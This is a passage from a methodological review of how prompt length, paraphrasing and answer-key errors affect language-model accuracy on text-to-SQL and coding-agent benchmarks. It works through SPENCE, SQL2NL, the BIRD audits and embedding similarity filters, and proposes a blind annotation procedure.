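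Padding also differs from paraphrase in that it adds text around the question and leaves the question itself intact, while a paraphrase adds words to the request that the model has to interpret. Adding "excluding France" can change the answer, while adding two blank spaces almost certainly cannot. A few added words could therefore do much more harm than the padding results suggest, but because of their meaning or grammar rather than their number.

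Du and colleagues link the losses in their experiment to a position bias that models acquire in training. If that is correct, the bias is unlikely to matter for paraphrases. Few training texts put a question 30,000 tokens after the facts it depends on, but questions that differ in length by three tokens are very common in training.

In the test closest in scale, Zhang and colleagues shortened the padding to 1,000, 100 and 10 tokens. Even 10 tokens caused some instability on MMLU-Pro, but mostly on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes at 10 and 10,000 tokens was 0.08, compared with 0.59 between those at 10 and 100 tokens. The effect of long padding is therefore not just a larger version of the effect of short padding.

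This test does not isolate length either, because ten tokens of random letters also make the message strange, and a model might react to that. Ten tokens of ordinary politeness could have a smaller effect or none. Among ordinary paraphrases, the evidence that length matters is weak. In *Hallucination-R1*, the paraphrases that caused errors were only slightly longer than the rest, and in SPENCE, accuracy fell with rank although the lengths barely changed.

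### Length-matched prompts for coding agents

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, separated the length of a prompt from its content. They preregistered their hypotheses and measures, then gave coding agents (language models that can read files, edit code and run tests) the same programming tasks with different text added to the instructions. The main outcome was the number of reasoning tokens a model used, divided by the number it used with the plain instructions.

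| Added text | Words added | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A restatement of the requirements | about 70 | about 1.0× |
| Background on unrelated debates in the company | about 85 | 1.03× |
| An instruction to develop and compare several approaches | 20 | 2.4× to 7.4× |

The shortest addition had by far the largest effect. In a follow-up with three models and six tasks, Weinberger and Hozez tested four new wordings of the instruction to compare approaches, along with controls of matching length. With the controls, reasoning length stayed between 0.96 and 1.05 times the baseline. With the instruction, it rose to 3.0 times the baseline for a concise wording and 6.7 times for a verbose one.

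The gap between 3.0 and 6.7 may not be an effect of length, because a verbose instruction could also describe the extra work in more detail or give it more emphasis. Padding the concise instruction with neutral words until it was as long as the verbose one would show whether length contributed.

The study measured how much the models reasoned, which can change without affecting accuracy. Agents told to compare approaches reasoned several times as much as those given the plain instructions, but with no measurable benefit. They completed 95.2% of tasks, compared with 96.5% under the plain instructions. A steady amount of reasoning also does not prove that accuracy would be steady on harder tasks, because success rates this high leave little room for a difference to appear.

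The prompts were also only a small part of the models' input. In the simpler of the two agent programs, the user's instructions made up less than 5% of the input, so 70 extra words hardly changed its total length. Added length could have a larger effect when a model receives a benchmark question on its own.

### When extra words help

Extra words can raise accuracy if they clarify the request. Weinberger and Hozez replaced one task's full description, which named the faulty file and gave the correct result, with a vague 20-word request to "improve the situation" in the price calculations. Across all tasks, such vague requests were shorter than the full descriptions but harder to follow. They had the lowest success rate in the benchmark, at 83%, and raised the amount of reasoning to 1.44 times the baseline.

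Similarly, adding "distinct" to the database question "Which countries are the singers from?" makes clear that each country should appear only once. In SQL2NL and SPENCE, where the paraphrases describe the reference query, additions like this could hide a small drop in performance caused by the extra length.

Meaningless padding cannot make a question less ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues had three models rate how ambiguous each question was, and the ratings were almost uncorrelated with how padding changed GPT-5.4's accuracy.

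Meaningful additions to a prompt can also mislead an agent. Weinberger and Hozez tested an agent on a task with an incomplete description. It failed no attempts with the plain instructions, but when they told it to work efficiently and stop as soon as the tests passed, it failed three of five because it never opened the file that listed the remaining requirements.

### A test for short questions

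None of these experiments shows what happens when a question grows from 12 words to 20. A suitable test would keep every word of the original question and add different kinds of words. The table applies this to the singers question.

| Version | Words | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from? |
| Short preface | 16 | Here is my question: What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from? |
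| Long preface | 20 | Here is the next question that I have: What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from? |
| Longer grammar | 16 | What are all distinct countries where singers who are above the age of 20 are from? |
| Added information | 16 | What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from? List each country once. |

If length itself lowers accuracy, the model should do worse with the short preface than with the original question, and worse still with the long preface. The three 16-word versions serve as controls for one another. If accuracy falls only in the version with the longer grammatical construction, the cause is sentence structure. If it rises only in the version with added information, the original question probably didn't make clear enough to the model what was being asked.

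The researcher should write several wordings of each preface and place some of them after the question. They should also check that versions with the same number of words have about the same number of tokens, and rerun every version.

A test with more questions can rule out smaller effects of length. Suppose 5% of results differ between the original and long-preface versions. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would extend about 1.4 points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to show whether length could explain a 10-point drop. Narrowing the interval to half a point either side would take about 7,700 questions.

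## Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

Two paraphrases can have about the same length and word overlap with the original question even though only one of them asks for the same thing. A question in BIRD asks how many active and closed "District Community Day Schools" there are in Alpine County, California. The table compares one of the question's SPENCE paraphrases with an invented paraphrase.

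| Source | Words | Jaccard | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPENCE, rank 3 | 15 | 0.50 | How many schools in the county of Alpine have a status of closed or active? |
| Invented | 16 | 0.52 | What is the total number of open and closed District Community Day Schools in Alpine County? |

The first of these two questions leaves out the type of school, so it covers every school in the county. An analysis that adjusts for overlap and length would still treat the two as a matched pair.

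Automatic checks of form miss changes in meaning. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two small models about 600 school science questions, in the original wording and in a paraphrase written by the other model. A program rejected any paraphrase that was empty, identical to the original or much shorter. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the paraphrases, but manual inspection showed that some of them had added or dropped information. Navarro Carranza does not report how many, so how much of the drop they caused is unknown.

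### SPENCE's human check

Safarzadeh and colleagues had annotators compare the meaning of 100 Spider questions with that of their paraphrases at ranks 1, 5 and 10, making 300 pairs. The annotators, who did not know the ranks, labelled each pair equivalent, partially equivalent (the paraphrase shifts or omits a significant part of the meaning) or not equivalent. They judged more than 85% of the pairs equivalent, with no clear trend by rank.

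Up to 15% of the paraphrases may therefore have changed the meaning, at least in part. Suppose that a model answers 77% of the original questions correctly, including 77% of those whose paraphrases changed meaning, and that it fails on all of those paraphrases. The loss would be

0.15 × 77 = 11.6 points

That could account for much of the drop on Spider. If the affected questions were easier than average, the loss could reach 15 points. The real loss is probably much smaller, because a slight shift in meaning may not change the correct query, and two different queries can return the same result.

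This bound applies to the drop at one rank and does not explain why accuracy fell between rank 1 and rank 10. If the same share of paraphrases changed meaning at every rank and had the same effect, accuracy would be lower at every rank but would not fall from rank 1 to rank 10.

Paraphrasing errors could still produce a decline if they grew more serious with distance. Suppose 15% of paraphrases change the meaning at every rank, but these changes make a fifth of the affected correct answers wrong at rank 1 and four fifths at rank 10. The loss would grow from 2.3 to 9.2 points. Separate counts of "partially equivalent" and "not equivalent" labels at each rank would help test this, but Safarzadeh and colleagues report only the share judged equivalent.

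The sample is also too small to rule out a modest trend in the error rate. With 100 pairs at each rank, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two ranks extends about 10 points either way. The share of paraphrases that change the meaning could have risen from 12% to 17% undetected, which could add nearly 4 points to the decline.

The 100 questions may not be typical either. Each one needed paraphrases at ranks 1, 5 and 10, so the sample left out any question that had lost one of these to the filter, such as the singers question. All 100 came from Spider, so the check doesn't show whether paraphrases of BIRD questions keep their meaning.

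### Paraphrases that leave something out

All ten of SPENCE's paraphrases of the Alpine question leave out the type of school, which could easily change the answer. The California Department of Education's current directory lists at least three active schools in the county, each of a different type, and only one is a District Community Day School. The counts in BIRD's database may differ from those in the current directory.

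The effect on the score depends on the reference query, which Safarzadeh and colleagues do not print. If the two counts differ, there are two possibilities:

| Reference query | Correct answer to the original | Correct answer to the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Filters by type of school | Marked right | Marked wrong |
| Ignores the type | Marked wrong | Marked right |

The wording of the Alpine paraphrases suggests that the query ignores the type. In the Alameda example, where the query filters by the code 52, all nine published paraphrases mention 52. If the Alpine query had a similar filter, at least one of its ten paraphrases would probably mention it. Three of the ten also put "Active" and "Closed" in quotation marks, much as a query would.

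If so, the paraphrases match the answer key better than the original question does. Enough questions like this could keep accuracy on BIRD steady even if paraphrasing made the other questions harder.

The SQL2NL study has similar omissions. One Spider question asks how many countries each continent has and requests "the continent id, continent name, and the number of countries". Its paraphrase is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" The paraphrase does not ask for the id, and "distribution" could mean percentages, though Safarzadeh and colleagues present it as a simpler sentence with the same meaning. A model that returned only names and counts would have answered the paraphrase sensibly, but its result would not match a reference query that returns all three columns.

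Another question asks for the maker of the earliest car and the year it was produced, but all five published paraphrases ask only for the maker. A third question asks which grade has the most high-school students, and one of its paraphrases asks which grade "the majority" are in. The largest of four grades usually has less than half the students, so the paraphrase may have no correct answer.

Some of the changes are improvements. One original question asks about "stations" with a capacity of 5,000 to 10,000, but the database holds stadiums, and the paraphrases use the correct word.

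### Writing questions from the reference query

The model wrote its paraphrases from the schema and the reference query, as in SPENCE, so it could correct "stations" to "stadiums". If the reference query is wrong, though, paraphrases written this way will describe that wrong query.

Errors in BIRD's keys are common. Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, checked 498 questions from an official subset of its development set and found annotation errors in 52.8% of them. A question could have more than one kind of error:

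| Kind of error | Share of faulty questions |
|---|---|
| The query does not match the logic of the question | 29.3% |
| The query misuses the data or schema | 57.8% |
| The query or hint gets a fact about the subject wrong | 10.7% |
| The question is ambiguous | 29.7% |

For example, one question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. A paraphrase written from this query might ask about kindergarten to grade 12. A correct answer to that paraphrase would score a point, while a correct answer to the original would not.

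Jin and colleagues also showed that errors in answer keys can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. They checked 100 random questions from the development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and retested five text-to-SQL systems. The score of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. On 12 questions, CHESS went from wrong to right when they corrected only the reference query. In 11 of these, its original query already matched the corrected reference.

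Errors in an answer key can also lead to wrong answers being marked correct. Another system, OpenSearch-SQL, fell from 71% to 69% after the answer key was corrected, partly because it had made some of the same mistakes as the annotators. In four cases, both had left out DISTINCT when counting.

If paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 10 points on the 52% of BIRD questions without errors, a net gain of about 11 points on the other 48% would hide the drop, because 0.52 × 10 / 0.48 = 10.8. CHESS lost credit for correct answers on at least 11 of the 48 faulty questions, or 23%, so an 11-point gain is conceivable, but nobody has measured it for the models in SPENCE.

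The same effect could occur on Spider, so it explains the difference between the benchmarks only if BIRD's keys have more errors or more harmful ones. The audit does not settle this, because the other benchmark it covered was Spider 2.0-Snow, which is newer than the Spider used in SPENCE and contains different questions.

The estimated error rate also depends on the auditors. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found errors in 36.1% of the same BIRD questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), a longer version of Jin and colleagues' own audit, again reports 52.8%. According to ddkang's blog post of the same title, an AI agent first flagged suspected errors, and SQL experts then judged each one. The experts also searched the unflagged questions, but only for the kinds of error they had already found, so they could have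 missed other kinds.

The team has released corrected versions of the BIRD subset, so researchers could calculate the paraphrase drop separately for sound and faulty questions. If accuracy falls on the sound questions and rises on the faulty ones, errors in BIRD partly explain its flat curve.

### Similarity filters

SPENCE and the SQL2NL study both used embeddings to check meaning on a large scale. A model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The similarity of two texts with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

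cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

To check meaning, SPENCE used an encoder called E5-base-v2, and the SQL2NL study used Sentence-BERT (SBERT). The SQL2NL researchers judged from examples that paraphrases scoring above 0.6 keep the meaning, and more than 98% of their paraphrases scored above that. However, the group of paraphrases that includes the "majority" question has a published score of 0.60, which is at the cut-off.

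A cut-off of 0.6 is stricter for some encoders than for others. Foland (2025) notes in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* that many encoders give unrelated texts scores of around 0.4 to 0.7. The main encoder in that study gives them scores near 0.

Similarity scores can also depend heavily on shared words. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, showed this with 63 pairs of true paraphrases from the question site Quora. For each pair, they made three false paraphrases by swapping words within one of the sentences, such as "attack" and "funding" in a question about funding to protect Benghazi. The swaps kept the sentence's words and length but changed its meaning. Each model had to rank the true paraphrase above the three false ones, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

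They translated the true paraphrases into German and back, corrected by hand those whose meaning had changed, and repeated the test. The true paraphrases' average Jaccard similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.60.

| Model | True paraphrase ranked first, high overlap | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE encoder | 71.4% | 31.7% |
| SBERT encoder, version 1 | 74.6% | 28.6% |
| SBERT encoder, version 2 | 66.7% | 4.8% |
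| BERT classifier | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 76.2% | 73.0% |

After translation, the second SBERT encoder ranked the true paraphrase first in only 3 of 63 cases. It nearly always ranked a scrambled sentence with the same words higher.

The two classifiers, which Peng and colleagues had trained on labelled pairs of sentences, were much less sensitive to overlap. But when the researchers added five words of new information to one sentence of a true pair, the classifiers often still classified the two sentences as paraphrases. Such errors matter for database questions because a short added condition can change the answer.

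These results apply more directly to the SQL2NL study, which used SBERT, than to SPENCE. They also involve scrambled sentences that sometimes make no sense, while the SPENCE paraphrases are fluent. Researchers could run the same test on E5 or a newer encoder before using it as a filter, preferably with false paraphrases that omit a condition or a column.

If an encoder favours shared words, a similarity cut-off can increase the share of invalid paraphrases in a set. In an invented example, a set of 100 paraphrases has 40 valid ones with high word overlap, 40 valid ones with low overlap, and 20 invalid ones that have high overlap but omit a condition. If the cut-off removes 20 of the valid low-overlap paraphrases and only 2 of the invalid ones, 18 of the remaining 78 are invalid, and the invalid share rises from 20% to 23%.

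The filter has also removed half of the valid paraphrases with new vocabulary. If those are the hardest for a model, the measured drop will be too small. SPENCE's filter could have kept distant paraphrases mainly when they shared unusually many words with the original, which would make the decline with rank look less steep than it was.

Length can also affect which paraphrases pass a similarity check. Foland had a model write concise and verbose paraphrases of 490 short paragraphs and measured their similarity to the originals. Similarity was high and steady when the lengths were close, but fell when a paraphrase was much shorter or longer. A strict cut-off would therefore tend to remove the paraphrases whose length had changed most.

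The fall in similarity could reflect real differences in meaning, because a much shorter text usually leaves something out. It could also come from the encoder, if its vectors record length directly. Foland tested this by correlating each number in the vectors with relative length. No correlation was stronger than 0.45, and Foland concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift similarity much. But Foland checked each number separately, and many weak correlations could add up to a larger effect. The texts were paragraphs of 40 to 100 words, so the result may not hold for short questions.

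### Adjusting accuracy for doubtful paraphrases

The SQL2NL study proposes a way to allow for paraphrases that change the meaning. Annotators give each paraphrase a confidence score (CS) from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the original, and the true accuracy is taken to lie within this range:

A_true = A_para ± (1 − CS) × A_para

Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest replacing the human scores with embedding similarity, which averaged 0.81 on Spider. Llama 3.3 70B had a measured accuracy of 66.9% on the paraphrases (A_para), so the margin is (1 − 0.81) × 66.9, or 12.7 points. The resulting range of 54.2% to 79.6% includes the model's 77.1% accuracy on the originals, so by this formula, changes of meaning could explain the whole drop.

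That conclusion depends on reading a similarity of 0.81 as 81% confidence, which is hard to justify because a valid paraphrase and one that omits a column can both score 0.81. If we instead measure confidence by the share of paraphrases that score above the 0.6 cut-off, which is at least 0.98, the range narrows to between 65.6% and 68.2%, and nearly all of the drop remains.

The formula is also not a true bound. If a share e of the paraphrases changed the meaning, accuracy on the valid ones would be A_para/(1 − e) if the scorer marked all the invalid ones wrong, and (A_para − e)/(1 − e) if it marked them all right. The table compares the two methods.

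| Share with changed meaning | Range by the study's formula | Possible accuracy on valid paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65.6% to 68.2% | 66.2% to 68.3% |
| 15% | 56.9% to 76.9% | 61.1% to 78.7% |
| 19% | 54.2% to 79.6% | 59.1% to 82.6% |

SPENCE's human check allows for at most 15% of the paraphrases having changed meaning. If that many did, accuracy on those that kept it could still match accuracy on the originals. This is an extreme case, and different models wrote the paraphrases in the two studies, but it shows that a reliable count of changed meanings matters more than a similarity score.

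### What each check measures

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* applied several checks to its differently worded grading instructions, with these average results:

| Check | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | How many words the prompts share | 0.38 |
| SBERT similarity | How close their vectors are | 0.93 |
| Three model judges | How similar other models rate them | 79%, 81% and 84% |
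| Human annotators | Whether they require the same evaluation task | 76 out of 100 |

These numbers are on different scales, so the SBERT score does not show that the prompts were more alike than people thought. An average of 76 could mean that every pair was fairly close, or that three quarters were perfect matches and the rest almost unrelated, so it is not a success rate.

The researchers also tested whether people applied the different wordings consistently. Ten annotators rated 650 items, and their agreement across wordings was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement across wordings averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 when they received the same prompt repeatedly. The models' ratings depended heavily on the wording even though people evidently took the prompts to mean much the same thing.

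Embedding similarity did not predict how closely the models' ratings agreed. The correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant. However, nearly all the similarities were between 0.92 and 0.95, which is too narrow a range for a strong test.

The models' inconsistency is also a problem for anyone who uses a model to check paraphrases, because the model's answer about whether two questions are equivalent may change with the wording of its instructions. Running the check with several wordings of the instructions and reporting how often the answer changes would show how far to trust it.

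Faghih and colleagues used another automatic check, entailment in both directions, which requires each text to follow from the other. Peng and colleagues describe this as part of a widely accepted definition of paraphrase. Checking only that the paraphrase follows from the original would miss omissions. For example, a list of District Community Day Schools in Alpine is a list of schools in Alpine, but a list of all schools there may include other types.

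Entailment programs normally compare statements, so they may be unreliable on questions. They may also miss differences that matter only in a particular database. For example, if two columns contain different kinds of dates, a small change in wording may make the question refer to the wrong one.

For database questions, a stronger check is to have an SQL expert write a query from the paraphrase without seeing the original question or the reference query, and then compare the results of the two queries on the same data. But different queries can return the same result by chance, as they would on the Alpine question if the county had only one type of school. Jin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their audit by adding rows that made a wrong query return a different result. For a question about the slowest lap in a motor race, for example, they added a lap of just over 11 minutes,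 which a query that sorts times as text would put in the wrong place.

### A blind annotation procedure

Human annotation remains the most direct check, provided that the annotators do not know which result would help the study. For database questions, a suitable procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of paraphrases from every benchmark and rank, including some that the similarity filter rejected.
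2. Hide the rank, the similarity score, the name of the model that wrote the paraphrase, and whether any tested model answered correctly. Mix in some pairs with a known change, such as a missing condition, to check that annotators notice it.
3. Show two annotators the schema and both questions, in random order. Each annotator decides independently whether the questions require the same result, different results, or cannot be compared because one is unclear.
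4. Have different annotators judge whether the reference query answers the original, and separately whether it answers the paraphrase.
5. Calculate agreement before the annotators discuss anything. Then have a third person settle the disagreements, and keep the first labels.
6. Recalculate the paraphrase drop using only pairs that mean the same and share a correct reference query, and compare it with the drop on the full sample.

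Raw agreement is not enough, because annotators who call most pairs equivalent will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 85% of pairs equivalent and agree on 80% of them. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, so kappa is only 0.22. If they agreed on 92% of pairs, kappa would be 0.69. Safarzadeh and colleagues publish no agreement statistics for SPENCE and leave them to future work, so the 85% figure could come from careful, consistent labels or from fairly unreliable ones.

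The annotators in the judge-prompt study had a kappa of 0.78. This shows that they rated the pairs consistently, but not that the pairs were equivalent, because annotators can also agree that a paraphrase changed the meaning.

Detecting a trend requires a larger sample than SPENCE's. With about 400 pairs at each rank, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two ranks would be ±5 percentage points if 85% of pairs were equivalent. Covering ranks 1 and 10 on both Spider and BIRD would mean labelling about 1,600 pairs. If accuracy on Spider still falls from rank 1 to rank 10 among the pairs that pass both checks, changes of meaning cannot be the main cause of the drop.
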